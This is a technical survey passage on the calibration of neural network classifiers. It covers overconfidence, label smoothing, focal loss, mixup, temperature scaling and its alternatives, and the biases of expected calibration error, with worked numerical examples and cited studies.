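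Suppose a two-class network gives the true class of every training example a logit 2 higher than that of the other class, for a confidence of 0.88. Doubling all the logits raises the confidence to 0.98 and cuts the training NLL from 0.13 to 0.02. Suppose also that the network is equally confident on new examples but right only 90% of the time. Doubling the logits then lowers the NLL of each correct prediction from 0.13 to 0.02 but raises that of each wrong one from 2.13 to 4.02, so the average on new examples rises from 0.33 to 0.42. The doubling doesn't change accuracy, but it makes a well-calibrated network overconfident.

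Guo and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 epochs (passes through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and test NLL both dropped at once. For the rest of training, test NLL rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting, but only its probabilities got worse, so the error rate alone would have been a good reason to continue training.

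Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked the NLL of correct and wrong test predictions separately. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the NLL of correct predictions kept falling. The whole increase in test NLL came from misclassified images, on which the network became increasingly confident in the wrong class. The ECE rose at the same time.

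Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to growing weights. Larger weights produce larger logits, and the training NLL reaches its minimum only as the weights grow without limit. This may also explain why weight decay helped in the 2017 study. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, stopping training at the point with the lowest ECE on held-out data improved the ECE on test data but made the test error much higher.

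Models simpler than deep networks can also be overconfident. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, cite earlier work in which plain logistic regression was overconfident on high-dimensional data and regularization reduced the problem considerably. They also analysed a network in which the first layer is random and only the last is trained, which makes it simple enough to solve mathematically. With the best regularization, the network's calibration error follows a curve like "double descent", rising to a peak and then falling as the number of parameters grows.

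### When minimizing the loss gives calibrated outputs

Expected NLL is lowest at the true probabilities, but real networks rarely get close to those. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a much weaker condition is enough for calibration. For any strictly proper loss, such as NLL or the Brier score, a two-class model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function that remaps its output probabilities would lower its expected loss.

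If only 60% of the cases with an output of 0.8 are positive, changing that output to 0.6 lowers the loss. If 80% are positive, no other value gives a lower loss. The same proof works for every other output.

A network cannot compute every possible function, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for smooth corrections, which change similar outputs by similar amounts. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error that any such correction could achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, a measure without bins:

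smooth calibration error = the largest average of (y − f(x)) × η(f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output, y is the label (0 or 1), and η can be any smooth function with values from −1 to 1. The square of the smooth calibration error is never larger than the gap. For example, if no smooth correction could reduce the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A nearly calibrated model also always has a small gap.

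For actual networks the argument is informal. A few extra layers could compute any simple correction, so training should already have found any that would noticeably lower the loss. But training lowers the loss on the training set, while calibration depends on the loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the image classifiers of 2017 fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so the two losses were very different. A simple correction was still available for those networks, since Guo and colleagues calibrated most of them well by dividing all logits by one number, the temperature.

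Logistic regression can fail for a different reason. Suppose two classes are equally common, with the inputs of one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and those of the other from −1 to 3. The true probability is 0.5 everywhere between −1 and 1. Logistic regression can only fit an S-shaped curve, which rises throughout this range, so it is badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data. The theorems assume two classes and unlimited data, so they do not cover overfitting.

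### Label smoothing

If confidence rises because the loss can always fall further, changing the training labels can put a limit on it. Ordinary labels give the true class a probability of 1 and all others 0. Label smoothing moves a small share α of this probability to all K classes equally:

target for class k = (1 − α) × y_k + α / K

Here y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network outputs these probabilities. The true class's logit then exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91 / 0.01), or about 4.5, and a larger gap increases the loss.

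In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing with α = 0.05 reduced its ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%. Temperature scaling, applied after training to the network without label smoothing, reduced it to 2.1%.

They also tested English-to-German translation with a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They measured the calibration of next-token predictions, given the correct preceding words. Smoothing reduced the ECE from 5.6% to 1.9%. It also improved the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, but made NLL worse.

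Müller and colleagues had expected calibration to matter for translation because beam search uses token probabilities to decide which of several candidate translations to keep as it builds them word by word. But when they corrected the temperature of the ordinary model, its ECE fell to 1.8% and its BLEU score improved only slightly, so better calibration explains only part of the gain in translation quality.

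Smoothing can cause problems when a network's outputs go into a further step, such as ensembling. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020), a later study of translation and other tasks, confirms that smoothing slightly improves the BLEU score and calibration of single translation models. However, ensembles of smoothed models were worse calibrated than the single models, and their calibration worsened with each model added.

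Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing also makes a network a worse "teacher" in distillation, where a smaller "student" network learns from the teacher's output probabilities. Those probabilities normally show which wrong classes an image resembles, and smoothing removes much of this information. A digit classifier trained with smoothing had an error rate of 0.59%, and its student had an error rate of 0.91%. A teacher trained without smoothing had a slightly higher error rate of 0.67%, but its student's was only 0.74%.

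In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) argue that label smoothing merely lowers a network's confidence, as a temperature correction does, but without fitting the amount to data. They trained ImageNet classifiers with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on clean and corrupted images. Before temperature correction, smoothed networks had the lowest ECE. After a correction fitted on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. They advise training without label smoothing and correcting the temperature afterwards.

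### Focal loss and mixup

Focal loss changes the loss instead of the labels. If p is the probability that the network gives the true class, the loss for one example is

−(1 − p)^γ × ln p

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary NLL. A higher γ makes examples that the network already classifies with high confidence count less. At γ = 3, the adjustment to the last layer's weights is 0.4% as large as with NLL when p = 0.9, and 1.3 times as large when p = 0.1. Training thus continues to correct mistakes but does little to push a confidence of 0.9 closer to 1.

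Mukhoti and colleagues tested focal loss on a 50-layer ResNet with CIFAR-100. With γ = 3, focal loss reduced the ECE from 17.5% to 5.1% and slightly improved accuracy. Temperature scaling alone reduced the ECE to 3.4%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 2.0%.

Focal loss can also make a classifier underconfident. On film reviews, focal loss with γ = 3 raised the ECE of a text classifier from 7.4% to 16.1%. The best temperature for that network was 0.5, which means its confidence was much too low. Focal loss is not a proper loss, so minimizing it does not always lead to the true probabilities.

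Mixup creates new training examples by blending pairs of existing ones. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and combines the images and their labels in the same proportions:

new image = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2

new label = λ × label 1 + (1 − λ) × label 2

If λ is 0.7, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", and the loss is lowest when the network outputs those two probabilities. The network also rarely trains on the same picture twice, which makes the training set harder to memorize.

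Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested which of these two effects improves calibration. They blended the images as usual but gave each blend only the label of the image that made up the larger part. The calibration benefit of full mixup did not appear, so it depends on blending the labels too.

The amount of blending depends on a setting, also written α. When it is small, most blends are almost entirely one image, and when it is large, most are close to half and half. Thulasidasan and colleagues found the lowest ECE with α between 0.2 and 0.4, and that larger values made the networks underconfident. On ImageNet, mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing for only one of two networks.

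### The 2021 repeat on newer networks

By 2021, several new types of image classifier had appeared. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet. Three of the newer families were both highly accurate and well calibrated:

- Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with the network design developed for language.
- MLP-Mixer, which, like the Vision Transformer, does without convolutions (the small filters that slide across an image in LeNet and ResNets).
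- BiT, a kind of ResNet that learns from a large labelled collection before its final training on ImageNet.

CLIP, which learns from images paired with text and had no special training on ImageNet, was also well calibrated for its accuracy. Most of the models were still slightly overconfident, but much less so than those of 2017. But two of the new families, SimCLR (which first learns from images without labels) and ResNeXt-WSL (which first learns from social media hashtags), tended to be worse calibrated than ordinary ResNets of similar accuracy.

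Model size did not explain the differences in calibration between families. Within most families, the larger models had a somewhat higher ECE after Minderer and colleagues corrected the temperature, which agrees with the 2017 finding. But the larger models were also more accurate, and Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models at any given accuracy, so changing the size of a BiT model would not have closed the gap.

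The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences either. A small BiT model had an ECE of 1.85% after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 1.82% after 12.8 million and 1.85% after 300 million, again after temperature correction. For a larger model the values were 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4%. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is the main cause, since the two best-calibrated families do not use convolutions, but they did not test this by varying the architecture alone.

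Błasiok and colleagues attribute the better calibration of newer networks to their huge training sets, on which training loss and test loss are nearly the same. The BiT results fit poorly with this explanation but do not refute it, because all the BiT models had their final training on ImageNet, and correcting the temperature removes the general overconfidence that the theory is meant to explain.

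Minderer and colleagues also asked whether a user should prefer the more accurate model or the better-calibrated one. They compared a large and a small BiT model for a user who can reject doubtful predictions at a fixed penalty. The large model's error rate was 8 points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. It gave the lower total penalty unless the user rejected more than 70% of the predictions. A weakness of such comparisons is that changing the number of bins used for the ECE can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration.

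### Underconfidence in large pretrained models

Newer classifiers are not always better calibrated than older ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were all underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). Its ECE was also higher than the 5% to 6% of the 2017 ImageNet networks, although those were overconfident. Correcting the temperature reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

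Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they name architecture, pretraining, data augmentation (training on altered images) and regularization as candidates. In the 2021 study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was strongly underconfident and was the only model family trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup can all make a network underconfident, so newer training recipes may have overcorrected the overconfidence found in 2017. It is also unclear how common underconfidence is, because the comparison included only three new models.

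The results on ImageNet did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the Transformers on all four kinds of image. This contradicts the idea that Vision Transformers are better calibrated by design.

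Some models are underconfident for a simpler reason. CLIP and SigLIP classify an image by measuring its similarity to a text description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that using these raw similarities as logits gives almost the same probability to every class. The usual measure, cosine similarity, lies between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes, even a similarity of 1 for one class and −1 for all the others would give a confidence of only 0.7%. Dividing the similarities by a small temperature spreads the probabilities out, so this is consistent with the good calibration of CLIP in 2021.

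The 2017 finding no longer holds for image classifiers in general, though researchers still cite it as a general fact. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), for example, credits Guo and colleagues with establishing that accurate modern networks are "systematically overconfident". A large network trained with ordinary labels until it fits a small data set almost perfectly is still likely to be overconfident. A large pretrained image classifier can be either overconfident or underconfident, and only a test on labelled data from the intended use can show which.

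## Temperature scaling, a correction with one parameter

An engineer who has labelled data for testing a network's calibration can use some of them to correct it. The most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number, the temperature T. Guo and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as the simplest way to extend Platt scaling to more than two classes. It has five steps:

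1. Hold out labelled examples that the network does not train on. They can be the ones that engineers already use to choose training settings.
2. Freeze the trained network and compute its logits for the held-out examples.
3. Divide these logits by a trial value of T and apply softmax.
4. Choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on the held-out examples.
5. For every new input, divide the logits by this T before applying softmax.

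The corrected probabilities are

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

For example, at T = 1, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it, so the method can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. As T grows, the probabilities all approach 1/K, and as T approaches 0, the probability of the top class approaches 1.

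Temperature scaling does not change the predicted class, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order, and so does softmax. Accuracy therefore stays the same.

With more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change how different inputs rank by confidence. Suppose there are eleven classes and two images. On image A, the top logit is 1 above the second and 10 above each of the other nine. On image B, it is 4 above each of the other ten. At T = 1, the network is more confident about B (0.85) than about A (0.73). At T = 2, the other ten classes on B together gain so much probability that B's confidence drops to 0.42, while A's drops only to 0.60. This cannot happen with two classes, because confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits.

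### How the data determine the temperature

Suppose a two-class network always gives its predicted class a logit 3 higher than the other class's. Its confidence is 0.95. If it is right only 80% of the time, T should reduce the confidence to 0.8. A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a logit gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or ln 4, so the best T is 3 / ln 4, about 2.16. This lowers the NLL from 0.65 to 0.50.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. They also show that, at the best temperature, the network's actual NLL equals the NLL it would have if its probabilities were true. In the example, the original probabilities would give an NLL of 0.19 if they were true, but the actual NLL is 0.65. At T = 2.16, both are 0.50.

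A single best temperature exists only if the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. Otherwise the NLL keeps falling as T approaches 0, which pushes every confidence towards 1. This is most likely when the held-out set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at or above 1, which prevents the problem but also stops the method from correcting underconfidence.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature to calibrate probabilistic models. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested forecasts of yes-or-no events by estimating the value of the same factor, 1/T, that best fitted the outcomes. A value of 1 is consistent with calibration, and a value below 1 means the forecasts "vary too much", or are overconfident. Medical researchers still use versions of this test. Speech recognition engineers also used a similar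 scaling factor before 2017.

### The comparison of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling and five other corrections on 19 combinations of data set and network, 15 for images and 4 for text. Two of the five, vector scaling and matrix scaling, also act on the logits. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by a factor and adds an offset, both specific to that class. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus an offset. Histogram binning, an older method, sorts held-out predictions into bins and replaces each new prediction with the share of positive cases in its bin. The other two were isotonic regression and a method that averages over many ways of choosing the bins.

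The table gives the ECE for seven of the pairs.

| Data and network | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% | 0.58% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | no solution | 4.36% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% | 4.34% |
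| 196 car models, ResNet-50 | 4.30% | 2.35% | 2.37% | 10.50% | 1.74% |
| 20 newsgroup topics | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% | 3.60% |
| Reuters news topics | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% | 1.75% |

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in 18 of the 19 pairs, often by more than half. It had the lowest ECE of all the methods in 10 of the 15 image pairs and in none of the 4 text pairs. Where another method was better, the difference was usually less than one percentage point. The image results are a little more mixed than Guo and colleagues suggest when they write that temperature scaling outperformed all the other methods on images.

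On the Reuters articles, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.06 points, equivalent to about one of the 2,189 test articles. That is too little to count as evidence of harm. The network was already well calibrated, so there was little to correct. The NLL, which the method is designed to reduce, fell slightly on Reuters, as it did in all the other pairs.

Some of the alternatives also changed predictions. For more than two classes, Guo and colleagues applied histogram binning to each class separately, so the class with the highest corrected probability was not always the original prediction. On ImageNet, this lowered the ResNet's ECE to 4.36% but raised its error rate from 22.3% to 48.1%.

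### Why the more flexible corrections did worse

Temperature scaling is a special case of matrix scaling in which each new logit is the old one divided by T, with no contribution from the other classes and no offset. The best matrix therefore cannot have a higher NLL than the best temperature on the held-out images used to fit them. But on the CIFAR-100 test images, matrix scaling raised the ResNet-110's NLL from 1.50 to 2.56, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.04, which shows that matrix scaling had overfitted the held-out images.

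Matrix scaling does worse than temperature scaling when there are many classes because it has too many parameters to estimate from the held-out data. For K classes, it has K² weights and K offsets. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues had to estimate 10,100 parameters from 5,000 held-out images, and matrix scaling even raised the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. For CIFAR-10, they had to estimate only 110 parameters from the same number of images, and matrix scaling worked almost as well as temperature scaling. For ImageNet, they would have had to estimate about a million parameters from 25,000 images, and the fitting procedure did not converge.

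Vector scaling has only 2K parameters, or 200 for CIFAR-100, and did not overfit badly. But it learned nearly the same factor for every class, so the result was almost the same as with temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues conclude that the miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that most of the error was in the overall scale of the logits, which a single number can correct.

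Temperature scaling and the other two methods are all linear, since each computes new logits from weighted sums of the old ones. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that keeps the predicted class for every possible set of logits. (A linear correction may also add the same number to all the logits, but this doesn't change the softmax probabilities.) For example, adding 0.1 to the logit of one class changes the prediction for any input where that logit is below the highest by less than 0.1. A more flexible method that never changes predictions must therefore be nonlinear.

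Changing a classifier's predictions may correct some errors, so it is not always a disadvantage. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers because it cannot reduce their accuracy.

### When the order of the confidences is wrong

Suppose a two-class network makes half its predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and half with a confidence of 0.73, which correspond to logit gaps of about 3 and 1. If 80% of the predictions at 0.95 and 90% of those at 0.73 are correct, the network is more confident where it is less accurate. No temperature can fix this, because dividing both gaps by the same positive number leaves the less accurate predictions with the larger gap and so the higher confidence.

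A temperature of 1.51 gives the lowest NLL and lowers the two confidences to 0.88 and 0.66. The higher-confidence predictions are now less overconfident, but the others are more underconfident. The ECE stays at 0.16.

Another way of choosing T does not help either. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose the temperature at which average confidence on the held-out data equals accuracy. Average confidence falls steadily as T rises, so there is only one such temperature and it is easy to find. In the example, accuracy is 85% and average confidence is 84%, so T is 0.95 and the confidences become 0.96 and 0.74. The ECE is still 0.16. This method raises the network's confidence while the previous one lowers it, and neither corrects the order.

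On real networks the two methods rarely differ this much. Clarté and colleagues compared them on eight combinations of image data set and network. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, minimizing NLL gave a temperature of 1.37 and expectation consistency gave 1.38. In all eight combinations, expectation consistency gave an ECE that was the same or lower by at most half a percentage point. For the VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%, and expectation consistency reduced it to 4.8%.

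The temperatures differed more in simulations where the true probabilities did not follow a sigmoid curve. In one simulation, the true probability of a class was exactly 0.5 over a wide range of inputs and 0 or 1 elsewhere, and the temperatures differed by up to about 30%. Expectation consistency had the lower ECE in all the simulations. Clarté and colleagues explain that the temperature with the lowest NLL is the most probable one when softmax describes how the labels arise, but can otherwise be a poor choice. Their results on real images suggest that this matters little in practice.

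### Dirichlet calibration

A single temperature also cannot correct a bias for or against particular classes. Suppose a network gives dog and wolf a probability of 0.5 each on every photograph in a group, and 70% of the photographs show dogs. The two logits are equal, so dividing them by any T leaves them equal. Adding ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, to the logit for dog would give the correct probability of 0.7.

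Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, developed Dirichlet calibration for errors of this kind. It works on the network's output probabilities, so it also suits classifiers that have no logits:

corrected probabilities = softmax(W × ln p + b)

Here ln p is the list of logarithms of the original probabilities, W is a K-by-K table of weights, and b is a list of K offsets. The formula comes from assuming that the network's outputs follow one Dirichlet distribution for each true class. A Dirichlet distribution describes how lists of probabilities that sum to one vary from case to case. The logarithm of its density is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, plus a constant, so Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of the form above. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all the offsets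 are zero.

In one example, Kull and colleagues corrected a network that reads house numbers. The fitted table raised the probability of a 2 whenever the network gave a high probability to an 8. After the correction, the network confused 2 with 8 in 26 fewer cases. Temperature scaling could not have done this, because it never changes which digit the network predicts.

Dirichlet calibration has as many adjustable values as matrix scaling, so it can also overfit. When Kull and colleagues fit it to deep networks, they add a penalty to the NLL. The penalty grows with the squares of the offsets and the off-diagonal weights, but does not apply to the diagonal weights. The fit therefore stays close to a separate factor for each class unless the data clearly support an interaction between classes. They report that, with this penalty, both Dirichlet calibration and matrix scaling often beat temperature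 scaling, even with 100 classes and 10,100 adjustable values. The poor results that Guo and colleagues got with matrix scaling in 2017 therefore came partly from how they fitted it. In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer concluded that matrix scaling with the penalty can be as effective as vector scaling, so it is unclear how much the off-diagonal weights contribute.

Kull and colleagues also show that a network can have a good overall result and still be miscalibrated on single classes. After temperature scaling, a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 was nearly calibrated on the class it predicted. To check this, they drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the network's own probabilities and computed the ECE for each set. If the network is calibrated, its ECE on the real labels should be similar to these values. In 170 of the sets, or 1.7%, the ECE was higher than the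 real one, so a test at the 1% level did not reject calibration.

The same kind of test, however, clearly rejected calibration of the individual class probabilities (p < 0.0001). For one class, the predictions were off in the same direction in every bin, and for another they were off in the opposite direction. After Dirichlet calibration, the test no longer rejected class-wise calibration at the 1% level (p = 0.016), although it would have at the 5% level. The average class-wise error fell by only about 3%.

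### Temperatures that depend on the input

The network that was right more often at 0.73 than at 0.95 needs different temperatures for different inputs. A temperature of 2.16 would lower the predictions at 0.95 to 0.80, and a temperature of 0.46 would raise those at 0.73 to 0.90. Both groups would then be calibrated, and the more accurate group would have the higher probability. The predicted classes would stay the same because both temperatures are positive.

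Several methods use a small additional model to compute a temperature from the input or its logits, which means fitting many more values than a single T. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025) write in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps* that making the temperature depend on the input can improve calibration substantially. But they note that more flexible methods in general are slower, harder to fit and often no better than temperature scaling. They suspect that temperature scaling works so well because it rarely overfits.

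Their own method is a compromise with only two or three adjustable values. It passes each logit through the same curve:

new logit = −(c / a) × ln(1 + exp(−a × (z − b)))

The curve always rises, so the predicted class stays the same. Its slope is close to c for logits far below b and close to 0 for logits far above b, so it compresses high logits most. If a two-class network outputs logits of 8 and 4 for one input and 0 and −4 for another, its confidence is 0.98 for both. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = 1, the curve changes the first pair to −0.02 and −0.69 and the second to −4.02 and −8.00. The confidence falls to 0.66 for the first input and stays at 0.98 for the second. The curve therefore acts like a temperature that depends on how high the logits are, and it can change how inputs rank by confidence.

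Qian and colleagues tested three versions on five networks for CIFAR-100. They fitted each correction to 8,000 labelled images, tested it on 2,000 others, and repeated this with 20 random splits. All three versions had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on every network. The version with no limit on c was no better calibrated than the other two.

However, it made unfamiliar images harder to detect. Qian and colleagues mixed the test images with photographs of house numbers or classrooms and tried to separate them by entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes and should be high for unfamiliar images. On two of the five networks, the unlimited version lowered the entropy of more than half of the house numbers, making the network more certain about images that belonged to none of its classes. The best version first fits an ordinary temperature T and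 then sets c to 1/T, so that the new curve is never steeper than that of temperature scaling. It detected unfamiliar images as well as temperature scaling did and was better calibrated, though slightly more prone to underconfidence.

These results come from a single data set, and the correction used 8,000 labelled images, which is more than many users have. Mattei and Loureiro still consider the success of temperature scaling unexplained, because other researchers have shown that the best correction is usually nonlinear even in very simple cases.

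### Temperature in language models

Users of language models mostly know temperature as a setting for how random the generated text should be. This setting uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but the user picks T by hand instead of fitting it to labelled data. The software applies T to the logits of each token in turn.

Raising a classifier's temperature always increases the entropy of its probabilities for each input, unless they are already all equal. Mattei and Loureiro show that this does not hold for whole texts. In their example, a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 after a 1, and with probability 0.01 after a 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the two-token text from 1.08 to 1.05. At T = 0.1, about 60% of the texts start with 1, after which the second token is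 hard to predict. At T = 0.5, only 52% do, so more texts start with 0, after which the second token is almost certainly 0.

Applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts would avoid this effect, but it would require summing the probabilities of every possible text, which is not feasible for a real vocabulary. Mattei and Loureiro have not tested whether the effect is large in actual language models, but their example shows that changing the temperature token by token can affect the probability of a complete answer in ways that the results for classifiers do not predict.

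## How far the usual calibration error can be trusted

Guo and colleagues compared corrections by their ECE in 2017, and many differed by less than one percentage point. Whether differences this small are meaningful depends on how well ECE measures calibration. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht defined ECE for two-class tasks in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). They sorted predictions into ten bins and compared the mean predicted probability in each bin with the share of positive cases. ECE was one of five measures, including accuracy and AUROC, that they used to test a new correction.

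Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that this definition does not specify where to put the bins or what to do with more than two classes. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width and only the probability of the predicted class. Most researchers have followed them, usually with fifteen bins.

### Chance gaps in small bins

Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9. On average nine are right, but there is a 35% chance that all ten are right and a 19% chance that exactly eight are. In both cases the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1. The average gap over all possible results is 0.07 for ten predictions, 0.024 for 100, and 0.008 for 1,000.

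ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. More bins make this worse because each bin has fewer predictions. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 predictions near 0.9, the expected ECE is 0.008 with one bin and 0.07 with 100 narrow bins. With fifteen bins and probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfectly calibrated two-class model has an expected ECE of about 0.04 on 1,000 cases and 0.01 on 10,000.

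Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias under realistic conditions. The true calibration error of a real network is unknown, so they fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They computed the true error of these curves exactly and compared it with the error measured on artificial test sets drawn from them. Like several later studies, they squared the gaps before averaging and then took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The bias was largest, and ECE therefore least reliable, for perfectly calibrated models, which are the ones engineers most want to identify.

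The bias can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues compared the choices between histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression that result from different estimates of calibration error. Choosing by the ordinary binned error led to the same method as choosing by the fitted curves for only three of the ten networks, while choosing by a less biased estimate did so for seven.

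Small calibration errors are hard to detect with any of these estimates. In a simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect an error of 0.02. With fewer than 500, they could detect only errors above 0.10.

In "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017), temperature scaling cut a ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 by 15 percentage points, which is a large enough drop to show that the method improved calibration. Its ECE was only 0.06 points lower than vector scaling's, and with 10,000 test images that difference is too small to show which method is better.

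### Real errors that cancel

Suppose half of a model's predictions have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.98, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.82. With five bins of equal width, all the predictions fall into the same bin, where mean confidence and mean accuracy are both 0.90. The ECE is then 0, although confidence differs from accuracy by 0.16 in each half. With ten bins, the two halves fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.16.

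Even with ten bins, the ECE can be far too low. In an example from Nixon and colleagues, a model makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. Both groups fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where mean confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. If the groups were in separate bins, it would be 0.465.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They then corrected an ImageNet classifier with Platt scaling and measured its error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with fifteen bins and at least twice as high with more. They conclude that earlier studies underestimated calibration error. Part of the increase may be due to chance, however, because using more bins leaves fewer images in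 each.

The measured error can be too high because of chance gaps between confidence and accuracy, or too low because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. Roelofs and colleagues found both in simulations, where the best number of bins grew with sample size.

No estimator can avoid this problem entirely, because the true frequency could jump up and down undetected between the observed outputs. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proves that when a model's outputs cover some range around 0.5, any estimator of the squared calibration error has an expected value that is wrong by about 0.125 or more for some data, no matter how large the sample is. Every estimate therefore has to assume that the true frequency does not change too abruptly with the output.

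### Limiting the number of outputs

If a model can output only a few different probabilities, an analyst can count how often each one is right and needs no such assumption. Histogram binning produces such a model, but it needs a lot of data because it estimates each output from the labels in one bin. Kumar and colleagues developed the scaling-binning calibrator to reduce this need. It divides the held-out data into three parts:

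1. Fit a smooth correction, such as Platt's sigmoid, to the first part.
2. Apply the correction to the second part and choose bins that each contain the same number of corrected probabilities.
3. Apply the correction to the third part and average the corrected probabilities in each bin. For every new case that falls into a bin, output its average.

The third step averages probabilities instead of labels. If a bin contains ten cases with corrected probabilities between 0.68 and 0.72, their average is also in this range. But the average of ten labels with a true frequency of 0.7 typically differs from that frequency by about 0.14.

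With 1,000 held-out images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the scaling-binning calibrator had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. If the fitted curve has the wrong shape, the outputs will still be wrong, but the analyst can measure how wrong they are. Some detail is lost because the model gives the same probability to all the cases in a bin.

### Less biased estimates

One way to estimate calibration error better without changing the model is to use bins with equal numbers of predictions, also called adaptive or equal-mass bins. Image classifiers give most images a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most images into the top bin and leave very few in the others. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had less bias for all three data sets and all three binned estimates they tried.

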